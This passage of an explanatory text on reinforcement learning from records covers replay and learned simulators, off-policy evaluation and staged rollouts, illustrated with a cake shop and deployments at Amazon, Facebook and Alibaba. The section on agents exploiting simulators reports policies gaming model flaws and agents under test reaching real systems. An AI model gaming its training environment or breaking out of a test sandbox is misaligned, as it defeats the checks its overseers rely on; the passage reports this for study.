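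If the records contain only safe behaviour, the same instinct can keep an agent safe without an explicit penalty. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the records of 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the safety limit on about half the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialized method for each task. But on the four tasks that involved circling, it exceeded the limit several times over.

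In the shop, pessimism would stop an agent rewarded for cakes sold from ordering 20, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty did. But the agent would still not order 20 if a new school opened next door and 20 became the right order. If the owner has only ever ordered four, the agent will order four, whatever the reward is.

The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how good the past decisions were. When Li and colleagues tuned CQL with the true reward, the weakest of the four penalties did best on the cheetah's records from random, half-trained and still-learning agents, and the strongest did best on the two sets of records that included expert behaviour. An owner who believes the old orders were poor has reason to prefer a weak penalty, but the weaker the penalty, the more a mistaken estimate can mislead the agent.

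Li and colleagues suggest testing benchmark results by training the same algorithm again with zero, random and negative rewards. If the scores barely change, the success came from the records and doesn't show that the algorithm can learn from a reward. They also warn that social biases in past decisions can survive a change in reward. If a lender's staff rarely approved loans in one district, a pessimistic agent may go on refusing them there even after the lender corrects the reward.

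## Training in a simulator

In a simulator, an agent can try orders that are missing from the records. How far the designer can trust the results depends largely on where the simulator's rules come from.

| Simulator | Source of its answers | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Rules that people have written down | A board game, or a physics program for robots | Missing or approximate rules |
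| Replay | Recorded inputs, plus known rules for the effects of an action | A stock system fed with past demand | Actions that would have changed the inputs |
| Learned | A model trained on records to predict what happens next | A program that predicts a robot's camera images | Situations unlike the records |

A hand-built simulator of a board game can be exact because the game's rules are complete. Nobody can write down the rules for how customers come to a cake shop, but the rest of the business is simple arithmetic. Replay therefore takes the customers from the records and calculates everything else.

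### Replaying what the agent can't change

An exogenous input is something that affects the outcome but that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) writes the next state and the reward as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

where $\xi_t$ (xi) is the exogenous input at time $t$, and $f$ and $r$ are known rules. To try out a new policy, the simulator replays the recorded inputs and recalculates the states and rewards with the new actions.

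Suppose the shop counted eight customers on Monday, four on Tuesday and six on Wednesday. Ordering eight every day would have earned 32, −8 and 12, whatever the shop actually ordered. Replay can therefore value orders that the owner has never placed, provided the records cover the range of demand.

In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues used replay to train a stock-ordering agent at Amazon. They treated demand, suppliers' delivery times, purchase costs and selling prices as exogenous. Selling prices count as exogenous because Amazon mostly matches its competitors' prices. The stock level isn't exogenous, but the simulator can calculate it from deliveries and sales.

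Known rules also make learning faster, because the agent can calculate from each replayed day which way to adjust its order, without trying random orders. If the shop had ordered six cakes, one more would have added 4 to the profit on a day when eight customers came, and reduced it by 6 on a day when four came. Madeka and colleagues' best method works this way, calculating how each order affects all the later weeks.

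They also prove a limit on the error of replay. With $N$ independent products, $T$ weeks and a finite set $\Theta$ of candidate policies, the following holds for every policy at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|J - \hat J| \le T\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's true average return per product, $\hat J$ is its average in the replay, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible weekly rewards. With 80,000 products, a million policies and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1% of the widest possible range of returns. In real shops, a holiday or a recession affects many products together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

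### When the records hide demand

Replay needs the number of people who wanted a cake, which the shop's till doesn't record. Madeka and colleagues write the recorded sales as

$$\text{sales} = \min(\text{demand}, \text{stock})$$

Suppose the shop has always ordered six cakes a day. Its recorded sales are four on a third of days and six on the rest. The table shows what happens if a simulator treats these sales as demand. The owner's score is profit minus 10 for each customer turned away.

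| Order | True profit | Simulated profit | True owner's score | Simulated owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | −4 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 17.33 | 17.33 | 10.67 | 17.33 |
| 8 | 12 | 5.33 | 12 | 5.33 |

The simulator gives an order of eight a value of 5.33 instead of 12 because it never generates more than six customers. With six cakes on the shelf, it never turns a customer away, so the agent learns to order six. The new records will then have the same gap as the old ones. If the shop had always ordered four, the simulator would generate exactly four customers every day, and the agent would keep ordering four.

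An online shop can estimate the missing demand from visits to a product's page. Madeka and colleagues multiply the number of visits made while the product was out of stock by the usual share of visits that lead to a purchase, then add the result to the recorded sales. If the cake shop sells six cakes online, four more people visit the page after the cakes run out, and half of all visitors normally buy, the estimated total demand is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 cakes.

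This assumes that visitors who find the product sold out would have bought at the usual rate. Some of those visits may be the same person checking again. More records won't correct a wrong estimate. Madeka and colleagues show that the forecast's average error is added to the square root in their limit, so an error of 5% would matter far more than the 1% from having only 80,000 products.

### When actions change the inputs

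Even a perfect count of customers isn't exogenous in the sequential shop, because it depends on past orders. Replaying it can't show how many people would have come to a well-stocked shop. (Financial markets have a similar problem, since a large trade can move the price.)

This problem arises in video streaming, where an algorithm chooses the picture quality of each short piece of video. The usual simulators replay recorded download speeds. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small, low-quality pieces may record lower speeds than one that requests larger pieces on the same line. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates the underlying condition of the line, which the algorithm doesn't affect, and then predicts the speed that a different choice would have produced. In the shop, the counterpart of the line's condition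 would be the number of people who would come if nobody had ever left disappointed.

The method needs records from a trial that randomly assigns viewers to one of several algorithms. Random assignment should make network connections equally good in every group, so any difference in speed between groups must come from the algorithms, apart from luck.

Alomar and colleagues used their simulator to retune an existing algorithm. An ordinary replay predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, which would have been a reason to reject it. With real viewers, the new version stalled only 0.7 times as often as the rival.

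Amazon needed more than plain replay to decide where to keep stock as well as how much to buy. In *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management*, Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues (2025) give an example with ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. When four customers in Los Angeles order, all four units have to cross the country. If each city had held five units, the same orders would have shipped locally and cheaply, but the records don't include those shipments. Amazon's planning software could work them out, but it is too slow for the billions of trials that training needs. Savorgnan and colleagues therefore trained a faster model to imitate its results.

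Moving the stock also changes demand, because people are more likely to buy when delivery is fast. Suppose 20% of visitors buy with slow delivery and 30% would buy with fast delivery. The proposed replay keeps every recorded purchase and turns 12.5% of the other visitors into buyers, which brings the total to 30%. This keeps each simulated customer consistent with what the real one did.

### Small errors over many steps

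A learned model predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently, then 95% of 5-step runs will be free of mistakes, but only 37% of 100-step runs will be. As with imitation, one mistake can also make further mistakes more likely.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a limit on the resulting loss:

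$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true return, $\hat J(\pi)$ is its return in the model, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model's error per step is $\varepsilon_m$, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's error is 1% and the policy hasn't changed, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the true return can be at most 1.8 below the simulated one, and the highest possible return is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 but the limit on the shortfall is 198, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

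Their remedy is to start each simulated run from a real recorded situation and stop after a few steps. If $J_k(\pi)$ is the return estimated with simulated runs of $k$ steps, the limit becomes

$$J(\pi) \ge J_k(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy. Longer runs show more of what the new policy would do, which shrinks the first two terms, but they also add more model error. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 22 steps if the model's error is 1%, and seven steps if it is 5%. Above 10%, it is best not to use the model at all. Even the 22-step version allows a shortfall of about 6 out of 10, so the formula is more useful for seeing the trade-off than as a guarantee.

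Short runs worked much better in practice than the formula suggests. On a simulated four-legged robot, Janner and colleagues' agent needed 300,000 steps outside its learned model to match what a standard algorithm achieved in 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, runs that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, though single steps gave much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. The policy's returns in the hopper's model closely tracked its returns in the environment, so it didn't seem to be exploiting the model's mistakes.

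### Charging for the model's uncertainty

Janner and colleagues' agent kept collecting new experience, which corrected its model. With fixed records, a mistake in the model stays there. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore apply pessimism inside the learned simulator, by subtracting a penalty wherever the model is unsure:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The designer trains several models on the same records. Each predicts a range of outcomes, and $u(s,a)$ is the width of the widest range. If $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error and the designer sets $\lambda$ (lambda) high enough, the penalized return never exceeds the true return. This width isn't guaranteed to be such a limit, so in practice the designer has to choose $\lambda$ by judgement.

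This method can depart from the recorded actions when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, unlike methods that stay close to them. Yu and colleagues tested this using records of simulated animals that had learned to run forwards. They changed the reward so that a cheetah had to jump and an ant had to run at an angle.

| Task | Best recorded attempt | Best method that stays near the records | Learned model, no penalty | Learned model with penalty |
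|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumping | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

The penalty improved the average score on 11 of 12 standard sets of records. But on records from a single half-trained walker, the penalized agent scored 17.8, compared with 81.3 for a method that stayed near the records. Yu and colleagues suspect that such records contain too little variety to train a good model. On a hopper with partly expert records, plain imitation scored 111.9 and the penalized agent scored 23.7. So a learned simulator seems most useful when the records are varied or the goal has changed, and much less useful when the records already show one good way of doing the task.

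### Agents that exploit the simulator

An agent can exploit a faulty simulator just as it can exploit a faulty reward. *RENEW* (2026), which tries to repair learned models using people's preferences, calls this "model exploitation".

Hand-built physics has such faults too. A simple way to simulate a weight on a spring is to assume that its speed and the force on it stay constant during each small time step. With a typical step size, this makes the swing grow by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large, whereas a real spring's swing would not grow. The error grows more quickly for faster vibrations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Karl Sims used an evolutionary search to produce virtual swimming creatures in a simulator that used this method. The method worked well for ordinary movements, but the search found creatures whose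 movements exploited its errors.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), an agent trained to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of a video game. In one version of the copy, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The agent usually got a perfect score there, but in the real game it did worse than a random policy.

In a more recent case, a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports that the policy found a pose that made the simulated box teleport into the robot's hand. In another run, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in as if by an invisible force. The researchers ran the faulty policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model, which removed both exploits. This repair works because it collects data exactly where the model is wrong, but it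 requires running a policy known to be bad, which may be acceptable with a cardboard box but not with a patient.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' theory of reward hacking to simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if the simulator ranks any two policies in the opposite order to reality, as the shop's simulator does with orders of six and eight. If the agent may choose from a large enough set of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or values them all equally. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either, although in the theory of reward hacking it guarantees that some safe proxy reward exists. However, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to keep exploitation within a chosen tolerance, which fits with Janner and colleagues' success with short runs.

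Training can still succeed when a policy exploits the model's errors. In *PlayWorld* (2026), some robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. *PlayWorld* concludes that an imperfect model can produce real improvements, provided its false predictions don't dominate the updates that matter on a real robot. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to meet this condition by scoring how far each predicted sequence departs from reality and giving false ones less influence on the policy.

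Some agents go further and break the limits of the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases among 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour. The accounts were chosen because they were surprising, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. A simulator removes risk only if it is sealed off from real systems. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems, as reported in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI and in a July disclosure from Anthropic.

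### Checking the simulator against reality

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its results match real ones. The obvious test is to run the old policy in the simulator and compare the results with the records, but this misses the fault in the shop's simulator. With an order of six, the simulator produces the same sales and average profit (17.33) as the real shop. The fault appears only with an order the shop hasn't tried.

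A few real days of ordering eight cakes would expose the simulator's error. The simulator predicts that the shop will never sell more than six, so a single day with eight sales would prove it wrong. Five days of ordering eight would have an 87% chance of including at least one such day, and would reduce expected profit by about 27 in total. Measuring the average profit of ordering eight would take about 50 days. Testing one of a simulator's predictions often takes far fewer real trials than doing without the simulator.

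Alomar and colleagues had enough data to run a similar test without a new trial. They left out all the records of one streaming algorithm and predicted its results from the records of the others. Across their tests, the error in predicting the stalling rate was at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the expert-designed replay.

Holding back later dates for testing is a weaker test. Madeka and colleagues trained on 104 weeks of data and held back the last 19 for testing. Their best policy earned 79% of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned, compared with 65% for a standard ordering formula and 74% for an improved version of it. This shows that the policy hadn't merely memorized past demand. But the test used the same simulator as training, which assumed that suppliers always deliver in full, so any fault in the simulator's rules would affect both training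 and test results.

They therefore also ran a randomized live test on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Products managed by the learned policy needed about 12% less stock than those managed by the existing system, with no detectable change in revenue. Savorgnan and colleagues' newer model for several warehouses has less evidence behind it so far. They propose testing it on unfamiliar stock positions by running the company's planning software, but their preliminary results cover only positions like those in the records.

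### Varying what nobody knows exactly

Some of a simulator's settings will remain uncertain after calibration. The designer can draw new values for these settings from plausible ranges for each attempt, a technique called domain randomization.

Suppose the cake shop has a new supplier, who may deliver in full or may always deliver two cakes fewer than ordered. The shop pays only for the cakes that arrive, and the reward is the day's profit.

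| Order | Full delivery | Two cakes short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.33 | 16 | 16.67 |
| 8 | 12 | 17.33 | 14.67 |

An agent trained only on short deliveries will order eight and lose 5.33 a day if the real supplier is reliable. One trained on an even mixture will order six and lose at most 1.33 a day. If it can also remember past deliveries, it can order six on the first day and switch to eight if two are missing.

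The range has to include the true value. A wider range makes that more likely, but may lead to a policy that is mediocre everywhere. Randomization also covers only the uncertainties the designer thought of. For example, in the simulator that treats sales as demand, varying how often four or six customers come would never produce a day with eight.

Adding randomness to a learned model can also make it harder to exploit. *World Models* (2018) did this with its model of the fireball game, making the fireballs move less predictably than in the real game. Agents that did well in this harder version generally did better in the real game.

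The recent evidence from real robots is encouraging but narrow. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a model learned from fixed records with a penalty like Yu and colleagues' and reports that the policies worked on real robots. In *PlayWorld*, a robot that practised in a learned video model found a more stable way to grasp an object. Both results come from the methods' developers. A robot arm can also repeat the same grasp many times under nearly the same conditions, so its developers can find and correct a simulator's mistakes much faster than a shop could.

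## Testing a policy on records and in limited live use

A policy that does well in a simulator may still do badly with real customers. Before trying it on any of them, the owner can use the shop's records to estimate how well it would do, which is called off-policy evaluation. This wastes no cakes, but the estimates are often too noisy or too optimistic to rely on alone. A careful owner then runs live tests that limit the harm a bad policy can do.

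### Reweighting past days

Suppose the shop ordered six cakes on 90% of days and eight on the other 10%, chosen at random, and the staff counted the customers they turned away. The score is profit minus 10 for each customer turned away, and the owner wants to know what it would be if the shop always ordered eight.

Importance weighting gives each recorded day a weight that depends on how likely the new policy would have been to make the same choice. For a one-step problem, the estimate is

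$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy and $n$ is the number of records. A day with eight cakes has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and a day with six has a weight of 0. On average, the estimate equals the true score of 12.

This method doesn't require a model of the customers, but it does require the correct probability of each recorded choice. The behaviour policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. For example, an owner who had always ordered six would have no days to reweight when testing a policy that always orders a different number.

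A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. In the shop, this gives the average score on the days with eight cakes, and after 300 days it reduces the standard error from about 3.6 to 3.0. The variant is biased in general, but Voloshin, Le and colleagues found that it tends to be more accurate in practice (*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

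Even so, the owner can learn very little from 300 days of records. Ordering eight is truly better than ordering six by 1.33 a day, but the standard error of the measured gap is about 3, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that six will look better in the records. The gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 6,200 days, or 17 years. If the shop had ordered six and eight equally often, 1,600 days would have been enough.

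In the one-step shop, the owner can replay each day's customer count to work out what both orders would have scored that day, so they need only about 800 days. Replay doesn't work in the sequential shop, because orders there affect demand.

### Predicting values and correcting the predictions

Fitted Q evaluation predicts the new policy's action values instead of reweighting days. In each round $k$, it gives every record a target

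$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s'_i)\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a)$$

and fits the next estimate, $Q_k$, to these targets. This resembles Q-learning, except that the new policy's own choice replaces the maximum. Suppose the owner applies it to always ordering eight in the one-step shop, with a discount factor of 0.9. Starting from zero, the value of ordering eight is 12 after one round and 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 22.8 after two, and it settles at 120.

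Fitted Q evaluation works without the recorded probabilities, but it requires good coverage of the situations and actions that the new policy would bring about, and a model flexible enough to fit their values.

Evaluating a policy separately is safer than trusting the values the agent learned during training, because the agent searches for high estimates and so tends to favor overestimates. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learned values made one algorithm's policies look the best on simulated humanoid tasks when they were the worst. A separate evaluation reduced the overestimates in all the tasks and algorithms tested.

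A doubly robust estimate combines prediction with weighting. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the one-step version for a single record as

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, $\hat V$ is the average prediction for the actions the new policy would choose, and $\rho$ (rho) is the importance weight.

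Suppose the prediction comes from the faulty simulator that valued an order of eight at 5.33. On days with six cakes, the weight is zero, so the estimate stays at 5.33. On days with eight, the estimator adds ten times the prediction error, and that error averages 6.67. These days make up a tenth of the file, so the average correction over the whole file is also 6.67, and the final estimate is 12.

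The next table also shows what happens if someone records the chance of ordering eight as 20% instead of 10%, which halves the weights.

| Predicted score for eight | Recorded chance of eight | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 (wrong) | 10% (right) | 12 | 12 |
| 12 (right) | 20% (wrong) | 6 | 12 |
| 5.33 (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 6 | 8.67 |

The estimate is therefore good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known, as *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it. A good model can also reduce the noise in the estimate, but it can't remove the randomness in the rewards. In the shop, the standard error would still be about 3 even if the model predicted the average score of each order exactly.

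### Why weights explode over many steps

In a sequential problem, the weight for a whole stretch of decisions is the product of the weights for each step:

$$\rho_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

For the policy that always orders eight, a three-day stretch has a weight of 1,000 if all three orders were eight, and zero otherwise. Only one stretch in a thousand qualifies. In 300 days there are 100 such stretches, so nine times out of ten none qualifies and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is usually far too large in magnitude.

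Even with a milder change in policy, the records can carry little information. If the new policy chooses six or eight with equal probability each day, 300 records of five-day stretches carry about as much information as two records from the new policy itself. Weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that day reduces the noise, but Jiang and Li note that the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

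Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was clearly best. All the methods did worse on long sequences, especially those that depend on importance weights. Fitted Q evaluation did best when data was scarce, while methods that combine prediction with weighting did better when the model was badly wrong. The shop's owner could compute both kinds of estimate and treat a large disagreement as a warning, though agreement wouldn't prove that either was right.

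### Choosing among many policies

An owner will usually test more than one policy. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each with a true score of 12, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 17.6, even though each estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours policies whose scores were overestimated by chance.

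Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, write this as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimate and $\pi^*$ is the best candidate. On average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best candidate, and the winner's own true value is at most that high.

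In a simulated problem with ten actions, an automatic search tried 1,000 settings for training a policy and scored each result on the same 1,000 held-back records. When the behaviour policy was already good, the search chose a policy that was significantly worse, although its estimated score showed a substantial improvement. The search had reused the records for every candidate, so they were no longer a fresh test by the end. An owner should therefore keep another set of records untouched until the choice is final.

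Both the prediction model and the policy have to come from records that aren't used to evaluate the policy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that if only the prediction model is trained on separate records, a doubly robust estimate can still be too high, because the policy was chosen for doing well by chance on the same records used to evaluate it.

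Separate records don't help if the prediction models share a mistake. If we split the earlier file with equal numbers of fours and sixes in two and fit a straight line to each half, both lines will predict a profit of about 27 from ordering 20 cakes, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Importance weighting at least shows the gap in the data, because the file has no days with 20 cakes to reweight.

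This mistake is common in published research. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from learned policies. All but two used a predictive model to fill in the outcomes of decisions nobody had made.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated placing refugees in cities where no policy could beat random placement. The model-based method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%, while published studies had reported gains of 22% to 75%. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams has since responded to the criticism with estimates that avoid an outcome model. For policies tested on randomized records, Bastani and colleagues recommend importance weighting on held-back data, but they acknowledge that its estimates can be very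 noisy when there are many possible actions.

### Random choices can still leave gaps

Rawat tested offline selection in a simulated market. A firm offers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%, to each of 40 customers in turn. Customers compare the offer with the average of past discounts, so generous offers make later customers harder to please. The firm has to choose among six policies, and the best one offers no discount.

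Rawat generated three kinds of records, each with 500 runs of 40 customers. One came from choosing discounts at random, one from the firm's existing policy with some exploration, and one from a mixture of seven past policies, each used for whole runs. The table shows the average loss, over ten repetitions, from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. The true values of the six policies differ by at most 0.34, and picking one at random would lose 0.20 on average.

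| Estimate | Random discounts | Existing policy | Mixture of past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Importance weighting | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

When the discounts in the records were random, fitted Q evaluation did no better than choosing a policy blindly. This was because the records contained every discount, but the average past discount always stayed near the middle of the range. The best policy would have spent 75% of its time with an average past discount lower than 99% of those on record. Importance weighting also failed, because for most policies the 500 runs provided about as much information as two runs.

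The mixture worked better because some past policies had kept discounts low for a whole run. Likewise, if the sequential shop orders eight only on randomly chosen days, about one in ten, its records won't show how many customers would come after three months of well-stocked shelves. The shop could find out by ordering eight every day for months. Rawat's result comes from one invented market, so the numbers won't apply elsewhere, but the same gap in the records would arise wherever actions have slow effects.

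### Releasing a policy in stages

A new policy can first run beside the old system, receiving the same live information and recording what it would do while the old system makes the decisions. In the shop, the agent would write down its order each morning and the owner would ignore it. A few weeks of this can reveal a missing weather forecast, or an order of 20, but it can't show how customers would respond to different orders.

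Before the policy takes control, the owner should set hard limits and a fallback outside the learned part of the system. The ordering software could reject any order outside four to eight cakes, and order six whenever the agent returns no order. Rawat describes a cooling controller for buildings that predicts the effects of each action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and returns control to the old system if no action looks safe. The owner should also decide in advance what result would end the trial, because it's tempting to explain away a bad week afterward.

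The next stage is to try the new policy on a small, randomly chosen share of the traffic. A single shop has little traffic to divide, but a chain of 100 shops could use the new policy in five of them. If demand is independent across shops, the chain needs about 122 days before the advantage of ordering eight reaches twice its standard error. With 50 shops in each group, 16 days would be enough. A small share limits the damage but makes the test take longer, so the owner could start with five shops to detect serious failures and then expand to measure the benefit.

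Throughout the trial, the owner should chart the task metric separately from the reward, along with the number of customers turned away and the number of cakes thrown away. A reward that counts only cakes sold, for example, would not show an increase in waste.

### When the groups affect each other

Random groups give a fair comparison only if neither group affects the other. Suppose two branches on the same street are in a trial, and one orders six cakes while the other orders eight. Customers who find the first branch sold out walk to the second and buy cakes that might otherwise have gone to waste. The trial makes ordering eight look better than it would be if both branches did it.

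An alternating-period test, or switchback, avoids this by running the same policy in both branches and switching them together. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi alternates its dispatch policies this way, according to Rawat. If two policies ran side by side in one city, each would take drivers from the other.

Each period must be long enough for the effects of the previous policy to fade. In Rawat's account of the cooling controller, control switched daily, and the researchers discarded the two hours after each switch. They also compared only periods with similar outside temperatures and demand for cooling. The sequential shop has a harder problem, because customers lost during a week of sixes stay away during the following week of eights. If they never return, no waiting period is long enough, and the owner should compare branches in separate towns instead.

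Longer periods also mean fewer comparisons. A year of two-week periods yields only 26 results, however many cakes the branches sell.

### Facebook's production loop

Facebook's Horizon platform combines most of these steps. Its serving software logs each decision with its probability and a unique key, which engineers use to match the decision to an outcome that may arrive hours or days later. A checking tool then fits a model to the records. If nothing in the state helps predict the next state, the problem isn't sequential. If nothing in the state both responds to the actions and predicts the reward, it's enough to estimate the immediate reward of each action. Gauci and colleagues report that the tool caught many badly formulated problems before anyone spent time training on them.

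Horizon trains the first policy on records from the existing system and computes six off-policy estimates of its value, including doubly robust ones. On one Facebook dataset, the new policy's estimated reward was 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the old one. Engineers use such estimates to decide which policies to test live.

For push notifications, the learned policy compares the values of sending and dropping each message. It sends the message if

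$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(\text{send}) - Q(\text{drop}))}} \ge \text{threshold}$$

If sending is worth 0.5 more than dropping, the left side is about 0.62, so the message is sent at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.65. A separate controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of messages sent close to that of the old system. This prevents the new policy from suddenly sending people far more messages. It also makes the comparison fairer, because any difference in results is more likely to come from which messages the policy sends than from how many.

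Facebook ran the policy on a fraction of the traffic, with some added exploration. At first it did about as well as the old system, but it soon did better as Facebook retrained it each day on the results of its own decisions. Retraining on these results corrected mistaken values that the old system's records couldn't expose. The earlier estimate of 1.5 to 1.8 may be for a different policy, but the lack of a clear initial improvement is still a good reason not to treat such estimates as forecasts.

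Daily retraining also replaces the policy that passed last month's test. Each new version should therefore pass the automatic checks, and a small group should stay on the old system so that the company can still measure the difference.

### Learning after release

A pessimistic agent that has learned to order six won't try eight by itself, even after release. The owner could require it to order eight on one random day in ten, which would cost about 0.53 a day in expected profit, and let it become less cautious as the new evidence accumulates.

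Another approach is to keep several policies and learn which one to use in each situation. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a linear rule that learns from live results. The rule averaged 82.1 in simulated tasks, compared with 77.8 for a more flexible one, perhaps because a simple rule needs less experience.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves, making tea and packing shoes. The robots began with a policy trained on records of successful demonstrations, earlier failures and deliberate exploration by people. They then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

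During those hours, a central computer trained on a mixture of old and new records and regularly sent the updated policy to the robots. It used the same learning method as before the release, so the value estimates didn't have to adapt to a different objective. It updated only the part of the policy that produces movements and left the large network that interprets images and instructions unchanged. People could take over when a robot needed correction, and their actions became training data too.

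| Tasks | Imitation | Trained on records | After live learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four restocking tasks | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Four long tasks | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| All eight | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Most of the live improvement came on the long tasks, which take three to five minutes. A method that imitated successful attempts and human corrections had the same four hours of data but scored only 0.73 on those tasks, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The scores for long tasks are averages over individual steps, with half a point for a step that succeeded imperfectly or on a second try. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that the robots completed 91% of their attempts.

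Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. The robots could practise because someone was there to step in, and because a failed attempt at making tea does little harm.

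## Stock, pricing, dispatch and cooling: what deployments did

A pricing agent that sells thousands of products below cost can lose a lot of money in a day. Companies that use reinforcement learning for decisions with this kind of risk have mostly given the agent one small part of the decision and kept the rest of their existing system. Five cases are documented well enough to compare.

### Ordering stock at Alibaba

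Alibaba owns Tmall and sells more than 100,000 products there on its own account, from about 20 main warehouses. That makes over a million combinations of product and warehouse, each needing regular orders. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single learned policy has handled all of them since October 2025.

The textbook objective for this problem charges a fixed amount for each unit of unmet demand and another for each unit left over, much like the cake shop's charge of 10 per lost customer. Alibaba found both amounts hard to estimate, and it can't observe unmet demand anyway. It uses two measures that it can calculate from its own stock figures:

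- The stockout rate is the share of days on which the stock runs out.
- The turnover time is the average stock left at the end of a day divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit waits in the warehouse.

The agent minimizes a weighted sum of the stockout rate and the turnover time. Cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counts about as much as cutting the turnover time by two days.

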